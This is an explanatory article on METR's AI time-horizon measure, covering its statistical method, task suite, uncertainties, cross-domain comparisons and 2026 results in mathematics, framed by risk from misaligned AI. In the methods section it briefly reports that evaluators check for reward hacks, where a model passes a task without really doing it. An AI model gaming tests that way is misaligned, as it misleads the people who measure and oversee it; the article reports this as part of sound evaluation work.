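# AI time horizons by domain, and which domain matters for the risk from misaligned AI

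## What a time horizon measures

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task at which it has a given probability of success, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long a skilled person needs to finish the task. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. Its chart of time horizons against release dates is now one of the best-known gauges of how fast AI is improving. Most of the tasks used to produce the chart are software tasks.

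A model's time horizon varies widely with the kind of task. METR puts the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's 2025 model, at 122 minutes on its original suite of programming tasks and at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. In each case, the model fails about half the time at tasks that take a person that long. Which figure matters for the risk from misaligned AI depends on what a misaligned system would need to be able to do.

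An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that the people who build or use it did not intend. In a takeover, misaligned systems gain decisive control against the will of humans. Disempowerment is a broader term for humans losing effective control over their future, whether through a takeover or because AI systems gradually displace them. A domain is a class of tasks that draw on the same skills and tools, such as competition mathematics or operating a computer through its screen. A domain horizon covers only one domain's tasks. The headline horizon is the single figure that METR publishes for each model, based mainly on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks.

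### From timed humans to a fitted curve

METR first contracts professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them as they finish each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI system. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow worker than the ordinary mean is. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary mean is two and a half.

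The model then attempts the same task, typically six to eight times. It works through a scaffold, software that gives it tools and returns the results of its actions, and it has a token budget, which limits how much text it can process and produce in each attempt. An automatic scorer marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR's staff also look for reward hacks, attempts that passed without the model really doing the task, and rescore them where necessary.

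Each model now has a record of passes and failures on tasks of known length. METR fits a logistic curve to that record, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. With logarithms to base 2, the convention that Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, use in their statistical study of the method, the curve is:

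P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% horizon.

A model with h = 2 hours and β = 0.6 has even odds of success on a two-hour task. Each doubling of task length multiplies those odds by exp(−0.6), or about 0.55. At four hours the odds are 0.55 to 1, a success rate of 35%. At eight hours, four times the model's horizon, they are 0.30 to 1, a success rate of about 23%.

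The same curve gives a horizon at any other level of reliability. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the task has to shrink by a factor of almost five, to about 24 minutes, for the model to reach those odds. The 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon for the same model. A real model, OpenAI's GPT-5, had similar horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR's evaluation as relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

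The gap between the two figures depends entirely on the slope. With β = 1.2 and the same two-hour horizon, the 80% figure would be 54 minutes. With β near zero, the curve is almost flat, the model does about as well on day-long tasks as on short ones, and h means very little. This can happen in practice. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although price should roughly track the hours an engineer would need. In a METR note on the limits of time horizons, one of the method's main developers says they don't know why.

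On METR's own tasks, AI agents fail more often when the task is longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) suggests this is because agents tend to have the knowledge and skill for single steps but have more trouble stringing many steps together. A long task gives them more chances to go wrong and more earlier work to keep track of.

No evaluation has the data to support a 99% horizon, such as the roughly 36 seconds that the formula gives for the worked example. One might still prefer it to a 50% horizon, since a system that fails half the time would be a poor employee. The METR note estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task length, with well under 1% of them broken or wrongly scored. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect model would score at most 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

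The 80% horizon has a milder form of this weakness. A curve with only two adjustable numbers cannot fit its top and bottom separately, so a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at very hard tasks.

### Common misreadings

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, expressed as the time those tasks take a human. It does not measure how long a model can work unattended, though people often read it that way. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write code in one go where a person would revise it repeatedly.

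A model with a two-hour horizon cannot necessarily be relied on for every task shorter than two hours, because the 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, around its horizon at the time. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user cannot easily tell in advance which group a particular job belongs to. Some work is also worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are damaging and hard to spot.

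METR times people on self-contained tasks from projects they have never seen, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time. An eight-hour horizon therefore represents much less work than an experienced employee does in an eight-hour day.

Many short tasks do not add up to a long one. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as a one-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up and finish in an hour. METR has in mind long tasks such as debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried.

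### What the task suite contains and leaves out

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks from three collections. Time Horizon 1.1, the version METR adopted in January 2026, has 228. Of these, 66 are very short software actions from SWAA, which exists mainly so that the chart can include weak models from before 2023. Another 157 are software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems from HCAST, and five are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, in which the model has to optimise a result. A typical task is to implement a function or train a classifier. The shortest tasks are about a second long, and the longest is between 20 and 30 hours.

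The suite has few long tasks, and those are the ones that matter for measuring the newest models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has human timings for just five of them. The other 26 lengths are estimates. Across the whole suite, Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of tasks without usable timings.

The suite's tasks must be scored automatically, which explains most of what it leaves out. The tasks have clear goals and need no background knowledge of a project. None involves physical objects or interaction with another person, so the suite doesn't test whether a model can persuade, negotiate or manage. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on the messier tasks within the suite, and METR later found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test.

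A subtler bias arises because developers can train models on any task that has an automatic scorer, and they train extensively on such tasks. METR acknowledges in its note that it is hard to build tasks of this kind without overstating how well models do in real work. METR also tends to pick tasks that current models cannot do but might manage in a year or two, which is sensible for a benchmark but does not give a random sample of programmers' daily work.

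### The headline series

Kwa and colleagues plotted each leading model's horizon against its release date and found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. They fitted each model's curve without using release dates, so the method does not assume the exponential trend.

Using the larger task suite, METR estimated that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. The old suite had given 165 days for the same period. Some of that apparent acceleration came from the change of tasks. The new suite lowered the estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. For the whole period since 2019, using the old estimates for the earliest models, the doubling time was still 196 days.

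| Model | On METR's chart since | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | March 2025 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
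| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first five rows use the January 2026 re-estimates. The row for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in mid-January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be less than 15 hours. By early March, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of roughly 12 hours, and Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative.

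By May 2026, the suite was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart that month, it also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes, and a model that passes nearly every task produces few failures.

On 20 November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, with an interval of 2.1 to 4.9. Over a year, the horizon would grow about tenfold at the central estimate, about fivefold at the slow end of the interval, and more than fiftyfold at the fast end. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other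 new models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR's new tasks are also more open-ended, and models remain weaker where the work calls for judgment, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

### How exact the figures are

The growth rate of time horizons is much better established than the horizon of any one model. METR treats the human time for each task as if it were known exactly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) drops that assumption and carries the uncertainty in the human times through to the final estimates. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

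If METR's workers all took twice as long as the right reference group, every task length and every horizon would be twice as large as it should be. On a logarithmic chart, the whole line would move up and its slope would stay the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests one such error that the public data cannot rule out, which is that METR may have had stronger workers on the harder tasks. The METR note treats errors of this kind as a fairly minor concern, because the task lengths span a factor of about ten thousand. It also reports a concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that because most of the long tasks have no human timings, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

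Some known errors bias time horizons in opposite directions. METR ignores people who tried a task and failed, often for reasons that had little to do with its difficulty. Counting their attempts as evidence that the task is long raises the horizons by 28% to 47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis. But the longest recorded task times are probably overestimates, according to METR (2026), because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for that might cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, though the cut could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

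A few tasks can also change the result substantially. When METR excluded the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 12 hours to just over seven, almost entirely because the model had done so well on the excluded RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

The shape of the curve also means that failing easy tasks can lengthen a model's 50% horizon. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so when a model fails one, the fitted curve flattens, and this moves the 50% point to longer tasks. METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

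Equal steps on a time-horizon chart would not be equal steps in ability even if the horizons were exact. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time it takes a human, and found that it hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models' horizons rose through most of the two-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

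Extrapolating time horizons is even less reliable. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to the results from Time Horizon 1.1. All four match the past data about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely. The paper also argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

With errors this large, there is little point in comparing models whose time horizons differ by only 10% or 20%. The gaps between domains are much larger than these errors. METR has found that time horizons for operating a computer through its screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

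## How horizons compare across software, mathematics, computer use, driving and video

In July 2025, when the headline horizon of the best models was about 100 minutes, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains* compared it with horizons in other domains. The paper converted published scores on nine existing benchmarks into time horizons, which put programming, mathematics, computer use and driving on one scale. Those horizons are long out of date, but the gaps between domains have stayed useful for longer, and METR (2026) still relied on this comparison for the size of the gap in computer use.

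LiveCodeBench contains contest-style programming problems, and SWE-bench Verified contains real bugs from open-source software. MATH and a mock version of the AIME, an American contest for strong school students, test mathematics. GPQA Diamond contains difficult science questions. Models operate a desktop computer in OSWorld and websites in WebArena, and they answer questions about videos in Video-MME. For driving, METR used owners' records of Tesla's Full Self-Driving system.

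### From a published score to a horizon

METR's usual method needs every model's result on every task, but most leaderboards publish only one percentage per model. Some give separate scores by difficulty, as LiveCodeBench does for easy, medium and hard problems. For these, METR could still fit both the horizon h and the slope β by maximum likelihood, as it does on its own task suite.

An overall score alone isn't enough to determine both h and β, so for benchmarks that had only that score, METR assumed that β was 0.6, roughly the average on its own suite. It then found the h at which the curve's prediction, averaged over the lengths of all the benchmark's tasks, matched the model's actual score. Only one value fits, because a longer horizon always means a higher predicted score. METR tested this method on its own suite, where it had the full results for comparison. The resulting horizons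 were within a factor of two of the originals, and usually within 25%.

Multiple-choice questions need a correction for guessing. If a model that knows nothing would score c, the curve has to level off at c on very long tasks instead of falling to zero:

P(success) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−β(log2 h − log2 t)))

When a question has four options, the chance c of guessing correctly is 0.25, so a model scores 62.5% on tasks as long as its horizon. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so c is 0.001.

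METR also corrected for people who fail, by dividing the average human time by the human success rate. If a problem takes ten minutes and half of those who try it succeed, METR counts it as a 20-minute task, because that is the expected total working time if people tried it one after another until someone succeeded. METR made this correction for OSWorld, MATH and the AIME but not for its own suite, and it warns that this difference may make the software horizons look short next to the others.

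Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWORLD*, timed computer science students on the OSWorld benchmark's 369 tasks, which involve programs such as spreadsheets and image editors. The median time was 112 seconds and the students completed 72% of the tasks. Dividing the time by the completion rate gives a corrected length of about 155 seconds (112 / 0.72). Ho (2025) reports in *Where's my ten minute AGI* that the best system in May 2025 scored a little over 40% on the benchmark.

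Suppose, for simplicity, that every task takes 155 seconds. A 40% success rate means odds of 0.67 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 0.67 is about −0.41. Dividing −0.41 by a β of 0.6 gives −0.68, so the horizon is 0.68 doublings below 155 seconds, at 155 × 2^(−0.68), or about 97 seconds. A software horizon of 100 minutes is about 60 times as long. METR used the full distribution of task lengths, including some of 15 minutes or more, and its range of 40 to 100 times includes this figure.

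The assumed slope makes little difference here because 40% is close to 50%. A β of 0.3 would give 61 seconds and a β of 1.2 would give 123 seconds. The assumption matters much more when a model scores well above 50%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results for a revised OSWorld, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86% in August 2026. For that score, the same simplified calculation gives a horizon of nearly three hours with β at 0.3, 21 minutes at 0.6, and seven minutes at 1.2. METR had this problem with LiveCodeBench, whose true slope is much steeper than 0.6. The simplified calculation gave OpenAI's o4-mini a far longer horizon there than the full fit did.

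In mathematics, the correction for human failure can matter more than any other part of the estimate. METR had no timings for the AIME, so it divided the contest's 180 minutes among the 15 questions, assuming the longest takes five times as long as the shortest. This gives about five minutes for the first question and 24 for the last. METR then considered a contestant who gets about ten questions right, which it puts at roughly the top 250 in the United States, and estimated that this person has a 98% chance of solving the first question and a 10% chance of solving the last. The correction leaves the first question at about five minutes but raises the last to four hours. If the baseline were the very best contestants, the questions would count as shorter and the models' horizons would be shorter too.

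METR used a different method for driving. It counted an hour of driving without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task. A disengagement means the person at the wheel has to take over. METR took the average distance between disengagements from owners' data and converted it to time, assuming equal miles in the city at 30 miles per hour and on highways at 60. For a car that averages 100 miles between disengagements, this gives 150 minutes. If failures occur at a constant rate, the chance of lasting t minutes is exp(−t/k), where k is the average time between failures. This chance falls to one half at t = k × ln 2, or about 0.69k, so the car's horizon is 104 minutes.

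### Levels and growth rates in 2025

| Domain | Data | 50% horizon of the best models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | METR's suite, LiveCodeBench | 50 to 200 minutes (about 100 on METR's suite) | 2 to 6 months (about 4 on METR's suite) |
| Contest mathematics | MATH, mock AIME | 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months (about 3 on the mock AIME) |
| Science questions | GPQA Diamond | 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
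| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter, or roughly 1 to 2.5 minutes | similar to software |
| Driving | Tesla Full Self-Driving | similar to software in an early version | about 20 months |
| Video questions | Video-MME, CG-Bench | no meaningful horizon | none |

METR's suite is in the middle of the group at the top of the table, which suggests that its 100-minute horizon and four-month doubling time were not peculiar to the tasks METR chose. Horizons grew exponentially or slightly faster in every domain with a measurable trend.

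When two domains grow at the same rate, the ratio between their horizons stays constant and can be expressed as a delay. If the longer horizon is R times the shorter one and both double every D months, the shorter one trails by D × log2(R) months. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, or about 23 months if each doubling takes four months. Gaps of 40-fold and 100-fold correspond to about 21 and 27 months. METR estimates that computer use is about two years behind.

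GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a software horizon of 3.5 minutes on METR's chart. The computer-use horizon in May 2025 was shorter, at 97 seconds, so by this rough measure computer use was more than 26 months behind software.

A 50-fold gap in time horizon is equivalent to a two-year delay as long as the growth rates hold, though the delay sounds much less dramatic. Its length depends on the doubling time. A 50-fold gap is a delay of 11 months if horizons double every two months, and almost three years if they double every six.

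Driving's lag changes over time because its horizon grows at a different rate. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows 2.3-fold. Two domains that start with equal horizons would then differ by a factor of 28.

These growth rates are fairly uncertain. *Cross-domain time horizon*, an early version of the comparison posted for comment, reported that horizons grew about 50-fold in a year for contest mathematics and six-fold in three years for Tesla's system. Those figures imply doubling times of about two months for mathematics and 14 months for driving, compared with three and 20 months in the finished study. In both versions, horizons grow fastest in mathematics and slowest in driving.

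Horizons in other domains can also be much longer than in software. Ho cites Tamay Besiroglu's calculation that AI systems of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days in chess. Ho admits that the conversion from chess ratings to human time is speculative, but even if it is right, a long horizon in chess did not imply that computers would soon do a day's office work. Ho also points out that models in 2025 could already find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

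### When a domain has a horizon at all

A time horizon only makes sense if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR tested this with the slope β, which measures how quickly a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. It excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half of the models had a β below 0.25, which means that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. At a β of 0.25, a model that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would succeed at 30% of ten-hour tasks, compared with 12% at the 0.6 typical of METR's own suite.

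On benchmarks of video understanding, success declines too gently with video length to give a meaningful horizon. *Video-MME* (2024) reports some decline for every model tested. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, scored 81.7% on clips of under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 minutes to an hour. If typical lengths for the two groups are one minute and 45 minutes, the slope is roughly 0.15. METR calculates that on this trend the model's success rate would fall below 50% only on videos of more than 1,000 minutes, while the longest video in the benchmark lasts an hour.

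One possible reason is that most of a long video is irrelevant to the question. METR tested this by running GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions of CG-Bench, which records how much footage a viewer needs to answer each one. Length barely mattered even when measured by the needed footage alone. Each doubling lowered the success rate by 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a drop of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3. METR suspects that questions about long videos don't take more steps to answer than questions about short ones.

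The length of a video is also a poor measure of how long a person needs to answer questions about it. A commenter on the early version guessed that a practised person could answer a question about an hour-long video in five to ten minutes by skipping to the relevant part. The early chart showed Gemini 2.5 Pro with a video horizon of about 80 hours. Correcting a unit error reduced this to 80 minutes, and the finished study gives no horizon for video. Timing people on the questions might still reveal a horizon, but METR could not find such data.

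Price is also a poor substitute for human time, at least on SWE-Lancer, the benchmark of freelance programming jobs, where pay did not predict success. METR found this surprising because the jobs seem to require skills similar to those in its own suite, where task length predicts success well. It advises against calculating a "task value horizon" from such data and prefers to report the share of the available money that a model earns. Because nobody timed engineers on these jobs, and a client's price may reflect urgency or bargaining as well as hours, the SWE-Lancer result does not show that software tasks lack a time horizon.

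Human time can also predict success on a benchmark for weak models but not for strong ones. On GPQA Diamond, it appeared to predict the success of GPT-4 Turbo but hardly that of Gemini 2.5 Pro. By then the best models were doing about as well on the long questions as on the short ones. METR left out individual results of this kind, so the science horizons in the table come from models that still did worse on longer questions.

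METR could not test whether task length predicts difficulty in computer use, the domain with the largest gap, because it had no task-by-task results for OSWorld or WebArena. It lists those results first among the data it would like to have. The 97-second figure in the worked example therefore rests on the assumption that length predicts difficulty about as strongly on OSWorld as on METR's software tasks.

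Ordinary office work may well fail the test. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had experienced workers judge 41 language models' answers to more than 6,000 kinds of text-based job task. An answer succeeded if a manager would accept it without edits. Each tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, or about 0.08 per doubling, which is far below METR's cutoff. When they fitted METR's data the same way, the slope was four times as steep.

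A horizon calculated from such a flat curve is close to meaningless. The line that Mertens and colleagues fitted to all 41 models crosses 50% at about 100 hours. If the models' success rates were only about five percentage points lower at every task length, it would cross at about 18 hours.

The slope was almost the same for computing and mathematical jobs (0.29 per tenfold) as for the whole sample, so subject matter alone doesn't explain why it is flat. Mertens and colleagues think the difference arises because METR's tasks mostly have definite answers, while theirs are open-ended. Their prompts also included everything a model needed and asked for no more than 700 words, so the models did not have to stay on track through a long piece of work. That may remove much of what makes long tasks hard for AI.

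The slope, β, affects a time horizon's growth rate as well as its level. In the logistic model, the doubling time equals β divided by the monthly gain in log-odds, so the same improvement looks faster on a flatter curve. The horizon on the job tasks doubles every 2.7 months, faster than METR's, although success rates rose by only eight to ten percentage points a year. With β at 0.6, the same improvement would give a doubling time of about 20 months. Mertens and colleagues prefer to report the change in success rates for this reason.

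By the same arithmetic, if OSWorld's true slope is 0.3 instead of 0.6, computer-use horizons were doubling twice as fast as METR estimated. The estimated growth is "similar to software" partly because METR assumed software's slope.

### Equal ratios are not equal steps

Even where task length predicts difficulty overall, difficulty may not rise evenly with length. METR's curve treats every doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption when they found the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes in METR's own suite. Their main model gives each of the 228 tasks its own difficulty, inferred from which AI models pass and fail it. It then relates difficulty to human time with a spline, a flexible curve that can rise steeply in some places and hardly at all in others but can never fall.

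To see whether the extra freedom helped, they split the task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. The new model beat the straight-line version on all 12 accuracy measures, although many of the margins were small. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of these models' horizons moved outside METR's original 95% intervals.

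According to Nguyen and Fithian, a time horizon has two requirements. The first is that human time predicts difficulty, which METR's β test checks. The second, which they call comparability, is that a given ratio of horizons represents about the same difference in ability anywhere on the scale. METR's suite does well on prediction overall but badly on comparability. A model with a 15-minute horizon has only slightly higher success rates, at every task length, than a model with a four-minute horizon, while a ratio of that size elsewhere on the scale corresponds to a much larger difference.

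This complicates the 50-fold gap in computer use, which runs from two minutes to 100 minutes. The gap covers 5.6 doublings, and 3.9 of them lie between two and 30 minutes. If difficulty in computer use followed the same curve as in METR's software tasks, around 70% of the gap would lie in the flat stretch, where each doubling takes little extra ability, and the difference in ability would be much smaller than "50 times" suggests. But the flat stretch was found in one collection of software tasks, and computer use could have one at different task lengths or none at all. For robotics, Nguyen and Fithian doubt that human time is even the right measure.

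This objection weakens the calendar delay less than the ratio, because software horizons did take about two years to grow from a few minutes to two hours, including the flat stretch. But the delay is only a forecast of when computer use will reach today's software horizon, and the forecast fails if progress in the two domains has different causes.

### Human times and the choice of benchmarks

Much of the human data behind the comparison is thin. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the study, provided the times for MATH by attempting 28 problems. For LiveCodeBench he used 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, based on how long similar ones took him while preparing for job interviews. SWE-bench Verified has estimates of how long an engineer who knows the code would need, whereas METR times people who have never seen it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026)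 fits METR-style horizons to a well-known set of mathematical programming puzzles and also cautions that the results depend on the human baseline and the family of tasks.

When METR checked its researchers' estimates of task length against real timings, 80% were within a factor of four, according to its March 2026 analysis. If every human time in a benchmark were wrong by a factor of four in the same direction, the software, mathematics and science horizons could fall in any order, because they all lie between about 50 and 200 minutes. The study therefore can't establish whether models in 2025 were better at mathematics than at programming. The same error would reduce a 40-fold gap in computer use to a tenfold one at worst.

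The timings for OSWorld probably err the other way and are too long. Xie and colleagues timed students who had basic computer skills but did not know the software. Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, reviewed the benchmark and suspects that many of the longest times come from people learning unfamiliar programs. Professionals who use those programs every day would be faster, so timing them would reduce the measured task lengths and widen the gap with software.

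OSWorld has other faults as a measure of computer use. Epoch AI found that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, and that a model can do much of another 30% with commands and short programs instead of the mouse, so a good score partly reflects programming skill. The benchmark's developers also changed most of the task instructions in July 2025, so scores from before and after that date are hard to compare.

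About 10% of OSWorld tasks have serious errors. If these all counted as failures, a perfect model would score 90%, and the simplified calculation would give it a horizon of only 33 minutes. OSWorld could be used to distinguish a one-minute horizon from a ten-minute one, but not to measure a horizon of several hours.

Newer benchmarks of computer use have longer tasks. *OS-Omni* (2026) covers five operating systems, and its tasks took people an average of 201 seconds. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks with a median length of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI. Human time is a flawed measure in this domain because people spend part of it waiting for programs to start and respond, which lengthens a task without demanding more skill from a person or an AI. In *OS-Omni*, Android tasks took people longer than macOS tasks (207 seconds versus 165) but required fewer steps (46 versus 89).

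Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) object in *BRIDGE* that METR's comparison depends on separate rules of thumb for each benchmark, and propose a method that needs no new human timings. They estimate each task's difficulty from which models solve it, then use METR's timed tasks to convert difficulty into human time. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, 92% of their predictions were within a factor of two of the recorded human times.

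This method works well for tasks that resemble METR's, but it could not have revealed the gap in computer use. It assumes that human time and AI difficulty are related in the same way in every domain, which is what a comparison of domains is supposed to test. If models kept failing at a screen task that takes a person two minutes, the estimated human time would be hours.

Better timings would not solve the problem of how the domains were selected. Like METR's own suite, the other benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to score and easy to train on, and METR expects all of them to be easier than real work in the same domain, by an unknown amount. It also thinks people may tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon, which would make growth look faster than it is across work as a whole. Management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States, are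 almost absent from the nine benchmarks.

Driving is the only domain in the study with data from everyday use instead of a benchmark, and it improved most slowly. This fits the worry about benchmarks but supports it only weakly, because the data come from Tesla, which was probably far behind Waymo, the leading robotaxi company. Waymo doesn't publish the figures METR would need. The discussion of *Cross-domain time horizon* mentions a claim that Waymo has one disengagement every 17,000 miles. At city speeds that would be a horizon of about 390 hours, more than a hundred times Tesla's, but the post's author doesn't believe the claim without a precise definition. The driving horizon therefore depends mostly on which company's cars are counted, and the 20-month doubling time applies only to Tesla's.

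Computer use was the study's only clear case of a domain with a short horizon, so METR could not tell whether domains that start far behind tend to catch up or stay behind.

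## Why horizons differ between mathematics, computer use and physical tasks

Whether a lagging domain catches up depends on what is holding it back. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) attributes AI's success in software to four conditions: code is text, which models work in; tests and compilers quickly show whether the work is right; decades of public code supply training data; and developers can copy and reset a practice environment almost for free. Contest mathematics has much the same advantages. A model that operates a computer through its screen has to work with pixels and clicks, and a robot lacks all four advantages.

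This fits the order of the horizons METR measured in 2025. But the conditions tend to occur together, so the order alone can't show which matters most. The evidence on each condition separately is more mixed.

### Automatic checking

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. Because there are so many attempts to score, this works best when a program can do the scoring. Grid Robotics cites a rule from the AI researcher Jason Wei, that the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Mathematics is highly verifiable. A program can compare a numerical answer with the known one, and it can check a whole proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments.

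Ease of checking seems unlikely to be the main cause, because computer use has lagged far behind even though OSWorld and WebArena also have automatic scorers. Games are a cleaner test because their rules settle who has won. Computers became superhuman at chess in 1997 but took about two decades longer at Go (2016) and poker (2017 to 2019), which are just as easy to score. METR attributes the delay to the much larger number of possible positions.

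Checking also helps a model while it works. In one experiment on RoboDojo, a set of simulated robot tasks, researchers stopped the software tools from reporting success, so the AI systems had to judge when they had finished. According to Grid Robotics, the average score fell from 83.2 to 63.5 for one system and from 42.0 to 26.1 for another. Both systems still kept more than 60% of their scores, so the missing signal accounts for only part of the difficulty.

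### Mathematics in 2026

The best case for automatic checking comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from a standard estimate.

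The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026). Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Mathematicians could be confident that the proof was correct before any of them had understood it.

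OpenAI had published results on many more problems six weeks earlier. On 6 October it posted 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to an unreleased model (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026). The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

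According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), about 63% of the 372 results are full solutions, and another 27% settle special cases. Only 78 are counterexamples, which a model might find by searching, and most of the rest are general proofs. One paper made the largest advance on the Riemann hypothesis up to that point. The zeros of Riemann's zeta function that were still in question all lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis places them on its centre line. The paper ruled out zeros in an eighth of the strip on each side, where earlier mathematicians had excluded them only from a narrowing sliver. This result took more than the standard three-hour procedure.

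### Why open problems give no horizon

None of this yields a 50% time horizon, because calculating one requires knowing how long the task takes a person, and no person had solved these problems. METR's correction for human failure can't be applied, because the share of people who succeeded is zero. The 167 years between Riemann's proposal and the proof can't stand in for one person's working time, because they include the careers of many mathematicians who built on each other's results and long stretches when few people were trying.

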